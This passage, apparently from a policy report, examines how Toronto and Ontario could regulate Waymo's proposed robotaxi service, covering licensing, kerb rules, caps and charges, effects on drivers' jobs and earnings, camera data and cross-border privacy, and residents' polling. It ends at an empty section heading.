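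The by-law then sets requirements for drivers, such as background screening. It could be read to mean that Waymo needs a company licence but can ignore the driver rules, because it has no drivers. It could also be read to require a licensed driver for every car, which would prevent the city from licensing a driverless service. The definition of operating a vehicle does not resolve this. It includes driving a car and making it available to the public, but excludes the services of a private transportation company. The by-law might not apply to free rides at all, since it deals with vehicles for hire.

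Council could remove the doubt by creating a separate licence for driverless services. The licence could make the company responsible for the duties the by-law now gives to drivers, such as returning lost property and accepting service animals.

Licensing would also let the city collect trip data. Toronto requires ride-hailing companies to submit records of every trip, including the distance driven on the way to the pickup and while waiting for a request. Young and colleagues used these records to measure empty driving. California's public reports on robotaxis are "highly redacted", according to Abdelhalim. If Toronto applied its current reporting rules to Waymo, the city would know more about the company's traffic than Californians do.

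### Caps, charges and kerb rules

Kerb rules are the easiest to apply because parking tickets go to the vehicle's owner, even when there is no driver. Toronto already decides where cars may stop and park. Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, for about US$65,000 in fines, according to *The Washington Post*. Fines of about US$110 each are unlikely to change how a large company runs its fleet. Toronto could get better results by requiring Waymo to program its cars not to pick up passengers in bike lanes or at streetcar stops, then checking the trip records.

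The by-law also prohibits limousines from waiting at the kerb without a booking. Council could extend that ban to robotaxis, but cars with nowhere else to wait might circle the block and add to traffic. A ban would work better with designated waiting areas off the main streets.

McGrath concedes that his proposed downtown cap would apply when demand for Waymo's service is highest. Toronto already limits taxi licences, to about 5,000 according to Global News, but has struggled to limit ride-hailing. Council froze new ride-hailing licences in October 2023 and lifted the freeze that December, after Uber challenged it in court. A freeze on driver licences would not restrain Waymo, so the city would have to limit the number of cars.

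A downtown cap could also increase empty driving if Waymo kept its spare cars just outside the boundary and sent them in for each booking. The city would have to count cars heading to a pickup as well as those with passengers, and monitor empty driving near the boundary.

McGrath's proposed licensing charge would act as a congestion charge, but its effect would depend on what the city charged for. A fee per empty kilometre would give Waymo a reason to reduce empty driving, which a flat fee per trip would not. At 20 cents a kilometre, the Californian average of 4.5 empty kilometres would add about 90 cents to the cost of a trip, and Waymo could lower that by positioning its cars better. Charging Uber and Lyft at the same rate would be fairer and would affect far more traffic.

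Both kinds of limit could be challenged in court. New York City tried to limit the share of time ride-hailing cars could spend empty in central Manhattan, but a judge struck down the rule in 2019 as arbitrary. Toronto has better records than most cities to justify such a limit, but Waymo could argue that a high licensing charge was really a tax.

### What Ontario could overrule

Under the City of Toronto Act, a by-law has no effect where it conflicts with provincial law. A by-law requiring a human in every robotaxi would be especially open to challenge, because Ontario's pilot regulation expressly provides for testing without one. A ban on stopping beside streetcar stops would be much easier to defend, since Waymo could obey it and still run a driverless service. The legal risk of caps and charges falls between these two. A cap of 300 cars might survive a challenge, but one as low as three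 would look like a ban on the service.

Ontario can also change the law to override a city's decisions. In November 2024, it required municipalities to get provincial approval for bike lanes that take space from cars, and gave itself the power to remove bike lanes on three major Toronto streets. A judge struck down the removal plan in 2025, but the province won at the Court of Appeal. The province banned municipal speed cameras in November 2025, although Toronto and other cities wanted to keep them. In 2017, an earlier government led by a different party refused to let Toronto charge tolls on two expressways. That is the closest precedent for a congestion charge, and it suggests that a change of provincial government would not necessarily leave the city free to regulate traffic as it chose.

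The city has asked the province to set limits. Curtis recommended strictly limiting each company's fleet until the company had shown that its vehicles could obey all the basic rules of the road. The letter also requested mandatory reporting on congestion and kerb use, data sharing with municipalities, consultation with transit agencies and clarity about whom police should charge when a driverless car is at fault. Ontario put none of this into the regulation when it extended the pilot. The Registrar could still impose similar conditions on Waymo's approval, and the city is more likely to get lasting limits if it can persuade the Registrar to do so.

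### Waymo's lobbying and the mayor's position

Waymo began lobbying the city almost a year before it announced its plan. Its registration of 6 November 2025 covered by-laws on automated driving, including ride-hailing and goods delivery, according to blogTO's *Waymo self-driving taxis could be coming to Toronto* (2025). Waymo's Toronto announcement, however, concerned only passengers. Tech Newsday reported that the registered lobbyists were Mawakana, the co-chief executive, and two other employees. The registration was part of a national campaign for which Waymo had registered six lobbyists, according to Penrose's *Alphabet-owned Waymo registers six lobbyists to promote self-driving cars* (2025).

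By April 2026, Waymo's staff and its lobbyists from StrategyCorp had spoken with transportation managers and members of Mayor Olivia Chow's staff, blogTO reported. Chow's press secretary said the company had not asked the mayor for anything specific and that regulating driverless cars was up to the province. The mayor's office told CTV News that Chow would not support Waymo "if it costs jobs".

The city has licensing and kerb powers that Mayor Chow could ask council to use. Her opposition would have little practical effect if regulation were entirely up to the province.

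Chow won re-election on 26 October 2026, ten days after Waymo's announcement. *Robotaxi and data centre lobbying set the stage for Council’s next term* (Elliott, 2026) reports that Waymo appeared in October's lobbying records and that the new council would first meet on 18 November. By early December, neither Chow nor council appeared to have announced a position on Waymo's plan or any new rules for robotaxis.

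### What happened when Minneapolis tried

Minneapolis tried to regulate robotaxis before Waymo opened a service there. On 1 October 2026, its council passed an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car. The monitor would need a driver's licence and earn at least the minimum wage, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). The rule would have taken effect in October 2027, which supporters said would give the city time to study the issue. They also wanted to protect thousands of ride-hailing jobs.

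Mayor Jacob Frey explained his decision to veto the ordinance the next day (Longworth, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026). His spokesperson had called the ordinance "a back door ban, and a bait for the state" to overrule the city. On 15 October, the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, two votes short of the nine it needed, so the ordinance failed (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Supporters promised to try again, and neighbouring St. Paul asked its planning commission to study rules on safety, data sharing and worker protections (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

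A monitor requirement would be even harder to defend in Toronto than in Minneapolis. Minnesota had not passed a law on driverless cars, so it was unclear whether Minneapolis had the authority to act. Ontario has already claimed that authority, and its government has been quicker than most to overrule its largest city on traffic. Toronto could more easily copy St. Paul's approach. Council could ask for a study now and have a driverless licence, kerb rules and data requirements ready before 2028, without first having to win an argument about whether to allow the cars.

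## Jobs created and jobs displaced

Waymo and its partners have promised Toronto hundreds of jobs, some of which will end when testing ends. A fleet of 500 robotaxis could make as many trips as about 900 full-time drivers. Because most of the city's ride-hailing drivers work part-time, thousands of them would probably each lose a little work, and they already earn very little after expenses.

### The work Waymo and Element have promised

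Element Fleet Management, which looks after vehicles for other companies, announced a multi-year partnership in June 2026 to support Waymo's fleets, starting in San Diego (Element Fleet Management, 2026). This was four months before Waymo's Toronto announcement. Element's tasks include managing vehicles over their working lives, running charging sites and coordinating maintenance, according to RTTNews' *Element Fleet Management To Partner With Waymo To Advance Autonomous Mobility*. Waymo remains responsible for the driving technology, Fleet Auto News reports, so the contract brings Toronto operations work but no software engineering.

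Waymo said in its announcement that, with Element and other partners, it would invest in "hundreds of roles over time" in fleet maintenance, validation driving, customer service and other operations. The companies have not said exactly how many jobs there will be, what they will pay, how long they will last or who the employer will be. "Over time" could mean hundreds of people working at once, or hundreds hired over several years as others leave.

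Many of these people may not be employed by Waymo itself. Waymo (2026) says partners such as Avis Budget Group, Moove and Transdev have helped create thousands of jobs in the United States, many of them "non-college and trades-work". If Toronto follows that model, pay and job security will depend on Element and its contractors.

Validation drivers are specialists who sit at the wheel during supervised testing. Running 50 test cars 16 hours a day, seven days a week, would take 140 specialists working 40 hours a week. Most of those jobs would end once the cars drove without a specialist, although Waymo would still need some drivers for new districts and car models. If "hundreds" means 300, nearly half of the jobs could be temporary.

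Cleaning, charging and repairing the cars would be continuing work that grows with the fleet, and it would have to be done near Toronto. Customer service could move elsewhere, as some of Waymo's remote assistance already has. Magna's assembly jobs are in Arizona.

### The Chamber of Progress estimates

After Waymo's announcement, Chamber of Progress promoted its study of automated ride-hailing in Canada, which points to economic and job benefits, according to BetaKit. The group, whose backers have included Google, calls itself a "tech industry coalition" in *Opportunity AV* (2024), an American study it commissioned from the consultancies Steer and Fourth Economy.

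The American study estimated that producing and deploying 1,000 automated vehicles a year would require about 190 workers, including those in manufacturing. Chamber of Progress' *New Study* (2024) put the total at more than 114,000 workers over 15 years, or up to 455,000 in an optimistic scenario. At 190 workers per 1,000 vehicles, the lower total implies about 600,000 new vehicles a year, or 150 times Waymo's current fleet. The lower total also includes only the workers the industry would need, without subtracting the drivers it would replace.

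The same ratio gives 95 workers for 500 cars, though some of those workers would be in factories outside Toronto. The study does not appear to count the people a taxi service needs to clean cars and help customers, so Toronto could still gain more than 95 jobs.

The consultants' later European studies have much larger totals. For the United Kingdom, Steer projected 52,000 jobs with 73,000 vehicles by 2050, or about 710 jobs per 1,000 vehicles, nearly four times the American ratio. PAVE's *Impacts of Automated Ridehailing Services in the EU* projected nearly 474,000 jobs in the European Union by 2050. The European studies probably also count jobs at suppliers and in the wider economy. A Canadian total means little unless readers know the fleet size, the kinds of jobs it includes and whether it subtracts lost driving work.

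### Who drives for hire in Toronto

Toronto had 80,429 licensed ride-hailing drivers and 6,981 licensed taxi and limousine drivers on 1 December 2024, according to the City of Toronto's *Analysis of Driver Wages in the Vehicle-for-Hire Industry* (2024). About a third of the ride-hailing drivers work on a given day. About half average three hours or less on the days they drive, while about 15% drive for eight hours or more. The city's data excludes food delivery, so some drivers who seem to work part-time may be working full days.

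Taxi drivers are more exposed than ride-hailing drivers. The number of taxi and limousine drivers had already fallen by more than half since 2017, and 72% of those who remained were 50 or older, compared with 19% of ride-hailing drivers. In a city survey, 71% of the 200 respondents from the taxi industry said this work was their main source of income. The figure for ride-hailing drivers was 65%, but full-time drivers were more likely to answer.

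The best evidence on earnings comes from *Analysis of Driver Earnings in Toronto's Vehicle-for-Hire Industry* (Young, Farber and Rahman, 2024). It uses city records of 84 million Uber and Lyft trips from January 2023 to April 2024, estimates drivers' pay from the companies' rate cards, and subtracts the cost of running each driver's model of car.

| Median ride-hailing driver, January–April 2024 | Per hour logged into the apps | Per hour from accepting a trip to drop-off |
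|---|---|---|
| Before expenses | $22.46 | $33.18 |
| After expenses | $5.97 | $15.35 |
| Share of drivers below the $16.55 minimum wage, after expenses | 98.8% | 58.2% |

About 17% of drivers lost money when the researchers counted all the time they were logged in. The expenses counted include about $3 an hour for a share of insurance, financing and fees, though people who would own a car anyway might not count all of that as a cost of driving for Uber. The RideFairTO Coalition and Rideshare Drivers Association of Ontario, which campaign for higher pay, used company reports and government data and estimated a similar range of $6.37 to $10.60 an hour after expenses.

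Uber presents the work more favourably. Its report *Driving Growth, Fuelling Opportunity* (2025), produced with the research firm Public First, says people who earn money through Uber's platform make 19.6% more than they would from their next-best alternative. Both findings could be true if drivers have few good alternatives, in which case losing even badly paid trips would hurt them.

Toronto's ride-hailing drivers were already spending more of their logged-in time waiting for requests before Waymo arrived. The share rose from 26% in 2023 to 35% in early 2024, although the second figure covers only four months. The number of licensed ride-hailing drivers also rose by 30% between the city's 2023 and 2024 counts. A fall in drivers' earnings after Waymo's launch would therefore not by itself show that robotaxis caused it.

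Since July 2025, Ontario has required ride-hailing companies to pay at least the minimum wage from the moment a driver accepts a trip until it ends. Drivers who lose trips to Waymo would spend more time waiting, and the law does not require companies to pay them for that time.

### Drivers' earnings in Waymo's American cities

Gridwise, an analytics company that tracks drivers' earnings, compared five American cities that have robotaxis with the country as a whole. Gridwise (2026) reported that drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.32% in the robotaxi cities and 2.56% nationwide between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025. For a driver who makes two trips an hour, the difference is about one fewer trip every 18 hours.

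Rideshare drivers' hourly pay rose by 1.0% across the United States between July 2024 and July 2025 but fell in four cities with robotaxis, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. Phoenix had the smallest drop, at 3.8%, followed by Los Angeles at 4.7% and Austin at 5.3%, while drivers in San Francisco lost 6.9%.

Newer figures are less discouraging. San Francisco drivers earned 16% more in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The median price riders paid stayed at US$16.95, but the median fee that Uber and Lyft kept fell from US$3.10 a trip to US$1.64. Across the five cities, average bonuses rose by US$0.93 a trip, from US$0.50 to US$1.43, while other incentives fell by only US$0.23.

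Competition from Waymo may have forced Uber and Lyft to give drivers a larger share of fares, but Gridwise cautions that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each market. Quarterly earnings can also rise because drivers work longer hours or because those who earned least have quit.

Waymo's riders may not all come from Uber. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used electronic receipts to follow established Uber customers in three markets from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate among people who had started using Waymo as among those who had not, and the Waymo users took more rides in total. This suggests that many Waymo trips added to Uber trips rather than replacing them. But the sample included only 268 Waymo users, all unusually frequent riders, and they might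 have taken more Uber trips if Waymo had not been available.

None of these figures measures how many drivers have quit because of Waymo. Some research summarised by UCLA Anderson Review suggests that adding automated cars to a ride-hailing fleet need not harm drivers and might even help them, depending on how the platform assigns trips. That result applies when one company dispatches both automated and human-driven cars, an arrangement Waymo has not announced for Toronto. With its own app, Waymo would have no reason to leave trips for human drivers.

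### How many drivers a fleet could replace

Any estimate has to assume a fleet size. Suppose Waymo has *F* cars in Toronto that each make *t* trips a day, and a share *s* of those trips would otherwise have gone to human drivers. If a full-time driver makes *k* trips a day, five days a week, the fleet replaces the trips of

*D* = 7*Fts* / (5*k*)

full-time drivers. Waymo's American cars make about 18 trips a day. In early 2024, Toronto's ride-hailing drivers averaged 6.6 trips per working day, and the breakdown of hours that Young and colleagues published implies an average day of about 3.7 hours. At that pace, a driver would make about 14 trips in eight hours.

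| Assumed fleet | Robotaxi trips a week | Full-time drivers replaced if half the trips would have been theirs | If all would have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cars | 12,600 | 90 | 180 |
| 500 cars | 63,000 | 450 | 900 |
| 2,000 cars | 252,000 | 1,800 | 3,600 |

The last column is an upper limit for each fleet, because some riders would switch from transit or their own cars. By the same method, all of Toronto's ride-hailing trips in 2025 equal the work of about 24,000 full-time drivers, so 500 robotaxis would replace less than 4% of that work.

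Even a 3.8% loss of trips could noticeably reduce drivers' take-home pay. If drivers stayed logged in for the same hours, the median driver's revenue would fall by about 85 cents an hour. Driving less would save some fuel and wear, but take-home pay of $5.97 an hour would still fall by 34 to 85 cents, or roughly 6% to 14%. If some drivers quit, the others would recover part of the loss.

The new jobs could replace much of this income for the city as a whole. At Ontario's late-2024 minimum wage of $17.20, about 310 full-time jobs would pay as much as 900 drivers keep at the median rate. Full-time drivers earn more than the median, so replacing their income would take more jobs. The money would also go to different people, and a taxi driver in his sixties is unlikely to retrain as an electric-vehicle technician.

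### Proposals to help drivers

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union wants a robotaxi impact fee of up to US$1, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Under Fire From Atlanta Drivers* (2026). Toronto could collect a similar levy fairly easily, because Uber passengers already pay 44 cents a trip in surcharges for city and accessibility fees, and in 2022 council approved a $1 surcharge on taxi trips. Revenue from a levy would grow with the robotaxi service, and the people who benefit from the service would pay it.

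A $1 levy on 500 robotaxis would raise about $3.3 million a year. That would give 900 full-time drivers about $3,650 each, or the 26,300 drivers who work on an average day about $125 each. The levy would also make robotaxis more expensive for blind riders and others who cannot drive, and Waymo could argue that it should not pay for losses nobody can trace to its cars.

A transition fund would concentrate the money on drivers who want other work. The City of Toronto's (2019) automated vehicles plan proposed a policy on retraining workers, and Waymo already supports technician training in the United States. Validation driving would suit people who drive for a living but is also the work most likely to disappear. The fund would need a rule on who qualifies, since many drivers work only a few hours a week and 63% of licensed ride-hailing drivers live outside Toronto. Requiring several years of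 full-time driving would favour those with the most to lose but exclude many people with smaller losses.

Ontario could instead slow the rollout. Uber is urging American regulators to stagger the introduction of robotaxis, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). Gradual growth would help ride-hailing drivers because they leave the work so often. Only 13% of those in the Toronto study made trips in all 16 months, so much of the reduction in drivers could come from people who would have left anyway. It would help taxi drivers less, since many have done the job for decades. A slower rollout would also delay any safety benefit and protect Uber from a competitor.

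Better pay rules would help drivers whether or not Waymo launches. New York sets minimum pay for a trip by adding amounts for distance and time, then dividing by the share of drivers' working time spent with a passenger. In an example from Young and colleagues, that share is 58%, so a five-mile, 20-minute trip with distance and time amounts totalling US$17.85 has a minimum of US$30.78. If robotaxis reduced the share to 50%, the minimum would rise to US$35.70.

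In Toronto, a minimum pay rule for drivers would have to come from the province, which regulates wages. The rule would compensate drivers for longer waits between trips, but companies could avoid some of the cost. In New York, one company responded to such a rule by locking drivers out of its app when demand was low, and some drivers said their earnings fell by as much as half. Higher minimum pay could also raise Uber's fares and lead more of its customers to switch to Waymo, which would have no drivers to pay.

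A cap on the number of human ride-hailing drivers carries a similar risk. It would give those who kept their licences more trips each, but Uber Canada (2024) argued against a cap, citing a survey in which 47% of riders worried about higher prices and 45% about longer waits. Once Waymo is operating, riders who face either could switch to a robotaxi, so a cap meant to protect drivers' incomes could reduce them unless it also covered Waymo's cars.

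## Cameras, maps and control of the data

Waymo's cars film the people they pass, and the company may store the recordings in the United States, where courts can order it to hand them over. Canadian privacy law limits what Waymo can do with images of people but does not require the company to store them in Canada. Waymo says it generally gives footage to American police only in response to a warrant or court order, but this is a company policy that it could change.

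### What the cars record

Waymo's Toronto page links to a privacy notice for Ontario. The company's general privacy policy (Waymo, 2026), last updated on 25 August, also has a section for Canadians. Under that general policy, the cars record video of the cabin during trips, but they record riders' voices only during calls with support staff or when a rider turns on the microphones. Waymo also collects routes, pickup and drop-off points, payment details and, with permission, the location of the rider's phone. Most riders need a Google account, but Waymo says it shares their data with Google only in limited cases, such as when Google provides a service to Waymo.

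The outside cameras film the street, and outside microphones listen for sirens, with safeguards meant to limit the recording of voices. An older Waymo help page, *Cameras inside the car*, says the company's systems are not designed to identify individual people from this data. That describes Waymo's own software, but someone else who obtained the video could still recognise a face or use a program that does.

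A mapping run collects the same kind of street recordings with no riders on board. The finished map does not need to show pedestrians, but the raw recordings include anyone who was on the sidewalk. The European section of Waymo's policy is the clearest about this. It lists mapmaking among the uses of camera recordings and says testing data may include faces and licence plates. The same sensors would presumably capture faces and plates in Toronto.

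Regular service would produce far more footage than mapping would. Toronto has roughly 5,600 kilometres of streets, so 500 robotaxis each driving 200 kilometres a day would cover the equivalent of the whole network about 18 times daily. The cars could pass along a busy downtown street hundreds of times a day.

The policy sets no fixed period for keeping any of this data. Waymo keeps names, emails and trip histories while an account is active. It may keep other information to settle disputes, investigate incidents or improve its products, but no longer than "reasonably necessary". Product improvement has no obvious end date, so the limit is hard for an outsider to check. Waymo does delete some video. When police served a warrant in April 2026, a few months after a San Francisco burglary, the company no longer had the cabin footage, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras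 Watching* (2026).

### Riders accept terms, but passers-by do not

Riders agree to Waymo's terms and can take another taxi instead, but they may not fully understand what they are agreeing to. In *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026), Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said passengers are probably not told everything about how the company will use their data. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the University of Toronto, was less concerned and compared the cabin cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror. Unlike a glance, a camera leaves a recording, but Toronto already requires security cameras in taxis, so filmed rides would not be new to the city.

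When a draft privacy setting became public, a Waymo spokesperson told TechSpot that riders would be able to opt out of having their data used to train Waymo's software, and that the company had no plans to use the data for targeted advertising. The current policy is looser, allowing Waymo to personalise advertisements using inferences from the information it collects, and it does not expressly exclude cabin video from this use.

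Someone walking past a Waymo has not agreed to any terms and usually cannot avoid the camera. Ontario has no general privacy law for private companies, so the federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) applies. Under PIPEDA, companies generally need people's knowledge and consent, may handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and should dispose of information they no longer need. Filming pedestrians to avoid hitting them is clearly appropriate, but keeping the footage for years to develop a product is harder to justify, especially since Waymo cannot ask for consent from a moving car.

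Canadians without a Waymo account can use a form to ask to see or delete their information. Waymo's *Exercising your privacy rights* offers a separate form for images from its cars' outside cameras, but only to residents of the United Kingdom. The person has to give a precise place, date and time, and Waymo answers access requests with a blurred video of about 30 seconds. Toronto could ask for the same form, although it would not help people who never noticed the car.

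In 2010, the federal privacy commissioner found that Google's Street View cars had collected personal information from unprotected Wi-Fi networks, including whole emails, in breach of PIPEDA. Google said the collection was unintentional. A company can therefore be wrong about what its own mapping cars collect, and a regulator may find out only afterwards. The commissioner can investigate and recommend changes, but must go to the Federal Court for a binding order and cannot impose fines for this kind of breach.

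### Whether American authorities could demand the recordings

The campaigners' objection about data depends on whether American authorities could order Waymo, a Californian company, to hand over its recordings. These would show Toronto's streets in detail and be updated frequently, and the people recorded might never learn of the order. McGrath expected the current tension between Canada and the United States to strengthen this objection.

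Waymo itself tells Canadians in its privacy policy that it may store their information abroad, where foreign police and governments may have access to it. PIPEDA permits this as long as the company protects the information and is open about the transfer. The federal privacy commissioner acknowledged in guidelines from 2009 that no contract can override the laws of the country that receives the data.

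An American court might still be able to obtain the recordings if Waymo stored them in Canada. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, requires communications and cloud-computing providers to disclose data they control, wherever they store it. Waymo sells rides, so it may not count as such a provider, but a cloud company that stored its recordings probably would. American courts also have older powers to demand a company's own records. In the 1980s they compelled the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with a Miami office, to produce records from its Caribbean branches.

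Storing the recordings in Canada would protect them more if a separate Canadian company held them and Waymo's American staff could not open them. But Waymo's engineers in California need driving data to improve the software. In 2022, Canada and the United States began negotiating a CLOUD Act agreement that could let investigators in each country send orders directly to companies in the other.

An American warrant has to describe what investigators want, which makes a bulk transfer of Toronto's street video unlikely. A narrower demand, such as for footage of one person outside one building, is more plausible. The US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches generally does not cover foreigners outside the United States, so a Torontonian would depend heavily on Waymo to challenge a bad request.

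Keeping Waymo out would remove only part of this exposure. Uber already holds Torontonians' trip records. Magna is Canadian, but the *Privacy Statement* for its delivery service also allows data to be stored in the United States and disclosed to foreign authorities. Waymo would add regular video of people who use none of its services. Measurements of kerbs and signs are not personal information, so if Canada considers the street map sensitive, it will need something other than privacy law to control it.

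### What police have asked for

American police have been requesting Waymo's video for years, often to find drivers who fled a crash. In 2019, police in Chandler, Arizona, needed a subpoena from a judge to get footage for a hit-and-run case, according to ABC15's *Chandler and Mesa police use Waymo video to help solve crimes*. In a Chandler hit-and-run investigation that year, police also asked Google for data on phones near the scene but suspended the case before Google replied, Phoenix New Times reported. Investigators can therefore ask both Waymo and Google, which are owned by Alphabet, for data about the same place.

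Los Angeles police obtained a Waymo recording of a human driver hitting a pedestrian and posted it on YouTube to ask for help finding the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. Toronto police could seek similar footage through a Canadian court order. Using it would reduce people's privacy but would also benefit injured pedestrians and cyclists.

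Other requests have produced little. In the San Francisco burglary, the thief left in a Waymo, but the account information did not lead police to a suspect, and Waymo had kept the faces of people outside the car blurred. Police sometimes get warrants to tow cars that may hold video to preserve the evidence, according to Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi*.

Police around Phoenix investigating hit-and-runs against Waymo cars in 2023 and 2024 repeatedly asked the company for video but never received it. Focal News' *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reported that 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes known to police there between September 2020 and December 2024 were hit-and-runs. Waymo replied that it generally requires a warrant or court order and will challenge requests that are too broad or lack a legal basis. A former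 prosecutor and an academic critic suspected that it was also protecting itself from liability, but neither had evidence. These refusals show that Waymo sometimes applies its policy even when another driver has hit its car and fled.

Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* called the company's stance "pretty remarkable", but the words "or court order" weaken it because investigators can get some court orders with much less evidence than the probable cause required for a search warrant.

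The policy also lets Waymo contact police on its own initiative, and PIPEDA allows companies to report suspected crimes this way. In July 2026, Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and called police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Police received the call as a report of a firearm, so a quick response was reasonable, but the case shows that cabin video can bring police to a rider even if police haven't requested it.

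Accounts conflict on whether police used Waymo footage of the 2025 immigration protests in Los Angeles. Gizmodo wrote that police had used Waymo footage in protest investigations, always with a warrant or subpoena, while Neuman found no evidence that police had used recordings of the demonstrations. Gizmodo also wrote that Waymo tells the public about police requests. A regular public count would help to settle such questions, but the company does not appear to publish one. Google reported nearly 290,000 government requests worldwide for the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of them. That total includes requests to Waymo but does not list them separately.

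### Quayside

Toronto has already had one long argument about data with an Alphabet company, Sidewalk Labs. In October 2017, Waterfront Toronto, a public agency created by the federal, provincial and city governments, chose the company to plan Quayside, a district of about 12 acres (five hectares) on the lake. Sidewalk Labs proposed sensors to track the movement of people and vehicles through public space, as well as air quality, energy use and waste. The benches would also have had sensors, according to blogTO.

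Sidewalk Labs said it would not sell personal information and would remove identifying details from its own data. But it could not promise that other companies working in its proposed Toronto district would remove those details at the point of collection. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising Sidewalk Labs, resigned over this in October 2018. The company then proposed an independent "urban data trust" to approve sensors and data uses, and critics objected that a private company was designing its own regulator. In April 2019, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association went to court to stop the project.

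That October, Waterfront Toronto got Sidewalk Labs to agree to drop the trust, accept the original 12 acres instead of the much larger area it had sought, and keep personal information in Canada. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic. The dispute over data had delayed Quayside and made it unpopular with many residents, but there is no good evidence that the dispute alone ended the project.

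The comparison with Waymo holds for people in public places. In both cases, an Alphabet company wants to record people who have not agreed to it, and Canadian law leaves many of the details to the company. Waymo would film a larger area, with cars recording streets across a whole service area instead of one small district.

Unlike a bench, however, a robotaxi needs sensors to detect the people around it, so Toronto cannot ask Waymo to stop filming altogether. Sidewalk Labs also needed public land and a contract, which gave Waterfront Toronto bargaining power. Waymo needs neither from the city, and the nearest equivalent is a provincial power, held by the Registrar, to attach conditions to Waymo's testing approval.

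### Privacy commissioners and possible safeguards

Daniel Therrien, then the federal privacy commissioner, told a Senate committee in 2017 that drivers needed clearer information about what connected and automated cars collect and who receives it. The committee's 2018 report recommended giving the commissioner stronger powers to investigate the industry and enforce the law. Ontario's privacy commissioner mainly oversees public bodies and has no general authority over Waymo. Brian Beamish, Ontario's commissioner during the Quayside dispute, criticised the proposed data trust in 2019 and called for stronger provincial law and independent oversight. By early December 2026, neither office appeared to have taken a public position on Waymo's Toronto plan.

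In its automated vehicle plan, the City of Toronto (2019) called for standards to protect the data of riders and people outside the vehicle. The municipal privacy law it cited applies to the city, not Waymo, so either Ontario would have to impose such standards or Waymo would have to accept them voluntarily.

A deletion deadline would probably protect Torontonians most, because no court can obtain footage that no longer exists. Ontario could require Waymo to delete ordinary street video within, say, 30 days, with longer periods for crashes and active investigations. Permanently blurring faces and licence plates before long-term storage would let engineers keep useful driving scenes with much less risk to the people in them, although it would make the footage less useful to police. Storing the footage in Canada would make Canadian oversight easier but would be a poor substitute for deletion,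 because US courts can order companies to hand over records held abroad, as they did with the Bank of Nova Scotia.

Public reporting would be the easiest safeguard to introduce. Waymo could publish how many requests it receives for Toronto recordings, which country's authorities made them, what kind of legal order they had and how often Waymo complied. American secrecy orders could keep some requests out of the count, but even incomplete figures would let Torontonians see whether Waymo was challenging requests as it says it does. The Registrar could require Waymo to publish these figures before the first car drives without a specialist.

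## What Toronto residents say they want

A month after Waymo announced its plan, 64% of Torontonians supported letting the company test its cars with a human driver. Only 36% supported paid driverless rides, while 51% opposed them. San Francisco voters were nearly as sceptical in 2023, but two-thirds were in favour by 2025. Support could rise in Toronto too, though probably by less than the gap between riders and non-riders in American polls suggests.

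### The November poll

The polling firm Liaison Strategies surveyed 1,000 residents on 14 and 15 November 2026, using automated calls to random landline and mobile numbers. Wilson reported most of the results, and Casaletto (2026) added the ranking of concerns in *Most Torontonians back Waymo testing, new poll shows*.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Testing with a human driver | 64% support |
| Paid rides with no driver | 36% support (13% strongly), 51% oppose (30% strongly) |
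| What should happen next | 35% keep testing with a driver and no public driverless rides; 30% try driverless rides in selected areas; 18% end testing; 11% allow an ongoing paid service |
| Effect on people walking or cycling | 45% more dangerous, 19% safer |
| Biggest concern | 24% snow and ice, 22% pedestrian and cyclist safety |
| Both rides cost $20 and arrive together | 71% choose a driver, 15% choose Waymo |
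| Waymo costs $5 less | 59% choose a driver, 27% choose Waymo |

The margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Opposition to paid driverless rides could therefore be between about 48% and 54%, so it may be just short of a majority, but opponents clearly outnumber supporters. Snow's two-point lead over pedestrian and cyclist safety is within the margin of error.

Among people aged 18 to 34, 47% supported paid driverless rides, compared with 22% of those 65 and older. The margins of error for these smaller groups are wider, perhaps six or seven points, but a 25-point gap is too large to be chance.

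Jobs, privacy and traffic, which feature heavily in the campaign against Waymo, each ranked below the two leading concerns. Residents may still worry about them, because Liaison asked only for the biggest concern. In London, where Waymo also plans a service, YouGov let people choose up to three. The Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports that 25% chose job losses, 7% privacy and 6% congestion. Few chose privacy even though only 17% of the same Londoners had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in robotaxi companies to handle their personal data, possibly because they worried more about being hit by the cars.

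Liaison weighted its results by age, gender and region to match the 2021 census, but weighting cannot correct for other differences between people who answer an automated call and people who hang up. The firm has a good record, and says in *Toronto* (2026), its September election poll, that it was the most accurate pollster in the 2025 Ontario election. But in this poll it was mostly recording first impressions. Voters in an election have usually had weeks to think about their choice. Torontonians had known about Waymo's plan for a month, and MobileSyrup had reported the first sightings of its cars less than two weeks before the poll. McGrath noted that robotaxis had "conspicuously not been debated" in the municipal election.

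### Two headlines from one poll

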